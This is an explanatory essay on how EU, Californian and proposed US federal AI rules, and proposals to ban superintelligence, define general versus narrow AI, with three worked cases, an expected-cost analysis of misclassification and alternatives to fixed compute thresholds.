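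The high-risk rules don't apply yet. They were due to apply on 2 August 2026, but the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) postponed them to 2 December 2027 for the eight areas and to 2 August 2028 for AI in regulated products such as medical devices, partly because the technical standards that companies could follow were late. The European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025), a timeline last updated in October 2026, records that the standards bodies missed two deadlines in 2025 and published their first standard for the Act in October 2026. The duties for general-purpose models have applied since 2 August 2025, and the European Commission has enforced them, with fines if necessary, since 2 August 2026. Models on the market before August 2025 have until August 2027 to comply.

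### Definitions in the United States

California's SB 53, which became law in September 2025, uses breadth only as a first step. The text, as reproduced in AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), an entry in an online archive of AI laws, defines a "foundation model" as one that is trained on a broad data set, designed for generality of output, and adaptable to a wide range of distinctive tasks. A foundation model is a "frontier model" if its training took more than $10^{26}$ operations, a thousand times the EU's indicative threshold. Most of the law's duties fall on frontier-model developers that, together with their affiliates, have more than $500 million in annual revenue.

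California's "adaptable" is looser than the EU's "capable", because it could cover a model that needs extra training before it can do a new task. This makes the Californian condition closer to a definition of agent breadth that includes small adaptations. The data condition instead concerns how the model learned. A model must meet all three conditions to count, so a system that became very general by practising in simulated worlds might be excluded because it might not have a "broad data set" in the ordinary sense.

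California's Department of Technology must recommend by 1 January 2027, and every year after that, whether to update the definitions of "frontier model", "frontier developer" and "large frontier developer". It doesn't have to review the definition of "foundation model", which contains all of the law's wording about breadth, so the annual review will mostly concern computing power and money.

Members of Congress have used similar definitions. According to the forum post *Congress Moves at Tech Pace*, Representatives Obernolte and Trahan introduced the FRONTIER Act on 23 July 2026 with four cosponsors from both parties. They took it from a discussion draft called the Great American AI Act, specifically the part on the most advanced models. The bill had not become law by early December.

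*Frontier AI Goes Federal*, an analysis by the Future of Privacy Forum, lists three notable differences between the discussion draft's definitions and those in the laws of California and New York. None concerns how general a model is. Under the draft, a company must have revenue of more than $50 million to count as a frontier developer, a "catastrophic risk" needn't come from a single incident, and a "critical safety incident" needn't involve actual harm.

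Revenue is easy to check, but it doesn't measure breadth. An earlier post, *The Best AI Bill Congress Hasn't Introduced Yet*, points out that a revenue test could exempt a large AI company that hasn't sold anything yet, and suggests Ilya Sutskever's company Safe Superintelligence as an example. Such a company could have a very general model and still have no obligations to the government under this definition.

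Small differences like these can have large effects. CSIS's *Toward a Federal Framework*, which compares American state bills with foreign rules, notes that countries and states disagree on key definitions and scope, and that such details have often held up legislation.

### Proposals to stop superintelligence but keep narrow AI

Misjudging breadth in a disclosure law causes too much or too little paperwork. Breadth matters far more in proposals to ban the most capable AI, because an exemption for narrow systems would determine which systems may exist.

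In his 2025 essay *Keep the Future Human*, Anthony Aguirre, who heads the Future of Life Institute, argues that the danger comes from systems that combine high autonomy, high generality and high intelligence. He would be more lenient with AI that lacks at least one of the three. A superhuman protein designer would be acceptable in principle because it has low generality. Aguirre also proposes caps on computing power, including a limit of $10^{27}$ operations for training.

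The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), which wants to prevent the development of superintelligence, published a draft international agreement later that year. The agreement would prohibit training above $10^{24}$ operations but let a technical body grant exceptions in fields the body considers safe, such as self-driving vehicles and medical technology.

Aguirre's proposal defines narrowness by what a system can do, so somebody has to measure the system's agent breadth. MIRI's exceptions define it by field, which is easier to check but less informative about a task's breadth. The field of "medical technology", for example, could include both a program that reads X-rays and a model that understands human biology well enough to design a virus.

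### Three cases

Suppose three companies each build a system. The first trains a speech recogniser with $10^{24}$ operations. The second uses the same amount of computing to train a model on DNA and protein sequences. The third builds an automated alignment researcher on top of a language model trained with more than $10^{26}$ operations.

| Rule | Speech recogniser | Biological-sequence model | Automated alignment researcher |
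| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| EU: general-purpose model | No, if it can only transcribe | Probably not, but arguable | Yes, if on the EU market |
| EU: narrow procedural task | Depends on what happens to the transcript | Not relevant to designing sequences | Not relevant to research |
| California's SB 53 | Too little computing | Too little computing | Yes |
| Aguirre's proposal | Spared as weak in generality | Probably spared | Depends on how the task is defined |

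Whether a transcription system counts as high-risk depends on what it is used with. Suppose an asylum office uses the recogniser to transcribe interviews. This could well count as a narrow procedural task, since turning sound into text seems much like turning scanned pages into text. But if the office then passes the transcripts to a program that estimates whether applicants are telling the truth, the combination is high-risk, even though the recogniser's own task hasn't changed.

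Error tolerance has little bearing on this test, although it greatly affects the breadth of transcription. A recogniser that drops the word "not" from an applicant's answer could change the outcome of the case, but its intended role is still to change the format of data.

Whether the biological model counts as general can depend on the measure of breadth. It generates no text, speech, images or video, so it falls outside the EU's indicative criterion, like the chess and weather models. But the Commission allows that a model can miss the criterion and still be general. Suppose this one can predict which mutations cause disease, design enzymes for industry and write the genome of a working virus, for thousands of species. These would be a wide range of distinct tasks under a count of kinds of situation, but not under an ability profile, since the model needs deep knowledge of one science and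 no understanding of people or language. The least-general-solver measure also gives a low result, because this model can do all of these tasks and little else.

None of these verdicts deals with the virus. SB 53 counts expert-level help with making a biological weapon as a catastrophic risk, but it applies only to models trained with more than $10^{26}$ operations that also meet its three conditions on breadth. A biological model trained with a hundred times more computing would reach that threshold, and lawyers could then argue about whether DNA from thousands of species is a "broad data set".

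The alignment researcher is the reverse case. Its developer may call it narrow, but that would make little difference under existing laws, because the underlying model writes text and code on almost any subject and is therefore a general-purpose model whatever job the company gives it. EU law could apply even if the company never sells it, because the European Commission treats internal use as placing a model on the market when that use is essential to a product or service for others, or affects the rights of people in the EU. Using the system to make a commercial chatbot safer might meet that condition. SB 53 covers internal use more directly, requiring large developers to manage catastrophic risks from their own use of frontier models and normally to send the state a summary of their assessments every three months.

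If a ban exempts narrow AI, whether a system is allowed could depend on whether it is classed as narrow. That classification depends on whether the system's task is to solve a fixed list of problems or also includes finding them. Alignment research requires skills that would probably also help a company build more capable models, so an exemption for "alignment research" could allow the kind of system the ban is meant to stop.

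### Who gains from a narrow description

Providers usually gain from a narrow description of their system's task, and they write that description themselves. Under the AI Act, a system's "intended purpose" is the use its provider intends, as stated in the instructions, advertising and technical documents. The provider then assesses itself whether the system qualifies for the exemption for narrow tasks. A company whose software helps a school choose pupils therefore has an obvious reason to describe the software as a tool that "organises applications".

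The European Commission tries to limit this in its draft. If a provider presents a system as useful for almost anything and doesn't consistently exclude high-risk uses, the system counts as high-risk. Forbidding such uses in the terms of service isn't enough if the advertising encourages them. This gives companies a reason to both describe and sell their products narrowly.

Providers that use the exemption must document their reasoning and register the system in a public EU database. The European Union simplified the database entry in 2026 but kept the duty to register, so officials and customers can still see who has claimed an exemption. The European Commission notes that national authorities can reclassify a system and fine a provider who misclassified it to avoid the rules. Osborne Clarke warns that the exemptions in Article 6(3) could be narrower than many providers expect.

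The rule against splitting has no obvious counterpart for general-purpose models, where the compute criterion applies to each model separately. A company could train 20 specialist models, each with $9 \times 10^{22}$ operations, and add a small program that sends each request to the right one. Each model would be below the threshold, but their combined training compute would be 18 times the threshold, and a user might not be able to tell the bundle from a general model. The Commission could argue that the bundle is one model, but the guidelines' examples all concern single models, so they don't help much with that argument.

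Distillation creates a similar problem in California. The definition of a frontier model counts the computing used for the original training and any later modification of the same model. It doesn't mention a new, smaller model trained on a frontier model's answers. Such a model might keep much of the frontier model's breadth with a fraction of the computing.

Established companies can also gain from a broad description of a competitor's system. A firm with a large legal department can afford documentation more easily than a start-up with one speech recogniser. Regulators should therefore be wary of descriptions from a provider's competitors as well as from the provider.

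### What each kind of error costs

A regulator can wrongly exempt a general system or wrongly regulate a narrow one. Let $p$ be the probability that the system is general, $M$ the expected harm from exempting it if it is, and $B$ the cost of regulating it if it is not. Exempting the system has the lower expected cost when $pM < (1-p)B$, or

$$p < \frac{B}{B+M}$$

Suppose that, under a disclosure law, unnecessary compliance costs €200,000 and wrongly exempting a general system does €20 million of harm on average. The regulator should then exempt a system only if the probability that it is general is below about 1 per cent.

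For a ban, the cost of wrongly including a narrow system is much higher, because society loses the product altogether. If a drug-design program is worth €50 million and the harm is still €20 million, the cut-off rises to 71 per cent. People who propose such bans fear a catastrophe, so they would put the harm much higher. If the expected harm is €50 billion, the cut-off falls to 0.1 per cent.

These amounts are invented, but they show why two people who agree about how general a system is may disagree about exempting it. They also show why one definition of "narrow" is unlikely to suit every law. A borderline system may deserve an exemption from a ban but not from a duty to publish a summary of its training data.

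### Breadth as a substitute for danger

Critics of breadth tests can object that breadth does not measure danger. The biological-sequence model is narrow on most measures but could help somebody start an epidemic, while a small chatbot that can discuss many subjects tolerably well is much broader and could do little harm. If the aim is to prevent harm, it seems better to regulate harmful abilities directly.

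The best reason for laws to consider breadth is that it is a proxy for uses nobody can foresee. If a system only transcribes speech, a regulator can list the ways it might cause harm, such as a wrong dose in a medical record, and write a rule for each. Nobody can do this for a model that can do thousands of tasks, including some its users haven't thought of yet. The AI Act reflects this difference. It lists high-risk uses for systems with a known purpose and sets separate duties for providers of general-purpose models, who have to tell other businesses what their models can do.

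This is a good reason to impose extra duties on broad systems but a much weaker reason to exempt narrow ones, because the uses a regulator can foresee for a narrow system may include a terrible one. The biological model therefore needs a rule about biological design that applies at any level of breadth. An exemption for narrow systems should cover only the duties that exist because of unforeseen uses.

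The reply also works only if the law measures what a system could do. A general model used only to sort letters has a narrow task, but somebody could give it another task tomorrow. If the concern is unforeseen uses, the model's agent breadth matters, including what it could do after a little retraining. The breadth of its current task is almost irrelevant. Laws that exempt a system because of its task need some assurance that it will be used only for that task.

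### Alternatives to a fixed line

SB 53 contains useful standards for judging the alternatives. When the Department of Technology recommends new definitions, it has to consider whether developers can tell before training that a definition will cover them, how simple the definition is to apply, and whether outsiders can verify the result. A compute threshold does well on the first two. Outsiders can estimate how much computing a company used, but they can't easily verify it.

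Capability tests come closer to measuring what people worry about. The European Commission has left open the possibility of using benchmarks to decide which models are general-purpose. But nobody can test a model before it exists, and a company that wanted a low score could run the test with a poor harness. GPT-6 Astra's results on ARC-AGI-3 depended heavily on this software. Tests also cover only the abilities that someone thought to test, which is a serious gap if unforeseen uses are the reason for regulating breadth. They are better suited to known dangers, such as help with biological weapons.

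A *rebuttable presumption* keeps the simple threshold but lets the company argue that the threshold gives the wrong result. The AI Act already has one for the most advanced models. If training takes more than $10^{25}$ operations, the law presumes that a model poses "systemic risk", and its provider has extra duties such as testing for dangerous behaviour and reporting serious incidents. The provider must notify the European Commission within two weeks of meeting the threshold, or of learning that it will. It may argue at the same time that the model is less capable than the most advanced ones. The extra duties apply from the moment the model meets the threshold and end if the Commission accepts the argument, so a provider can't delay them by prolonging the dispute. The Commission can also designate a model below the threshold as posing systemic risk.

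The same approach would suit narrow exemptions, because it puts the burden of proof on the company, which knows most about the system. But the company would have to prove that its model can't do other things, which is difficult because failure at a few tasks may only mean that the developer didn't try very hard. A regulator could use the test for narrow solvers suggested earlier, which checks whether a system still fails at other tasks after a fixed amount of retraining. An outside tester should do the retraining, and the regulator should keep some of the tasks secret.

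The EU's definition depends on the word "distinct" but doesn't explain it. A regulator could help clarify the word by publishing rating rubrics that list abilities with examples of each level, and by counting two tasks as distinct if their demands on those abilities differ by a stated amount. ADeLe's raters agreed closely when they used such rubrics, so two officials would probably reach similar results. Raters should look at real inputs and outputs instead of the provider's description, so that companies can't influence the ratings through careful wording. The regulator would also have to decide how to treat any single score computed from the ratings, since a different formula can reverse the order of two tasks.

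Some supporters of the FRONTIER Act want independent organisations to apply these methods. In a statement published by Capitol Releases, Andrew Freedman, the head of the non-profit Fathom, argues that AI is hard to measure and changes faster than any law, so Congress shouldn't try to write perfect rules and freeze them. He would prefer a competitive market of verifiers who are accountable for real-world outcomes. Competition could improve the tests, but it could also reward verifiers for classifying their customers' products as narrow. The regulator could reduce this risk by assigning a verifier to each company and retesting a random sample of exempted systems.
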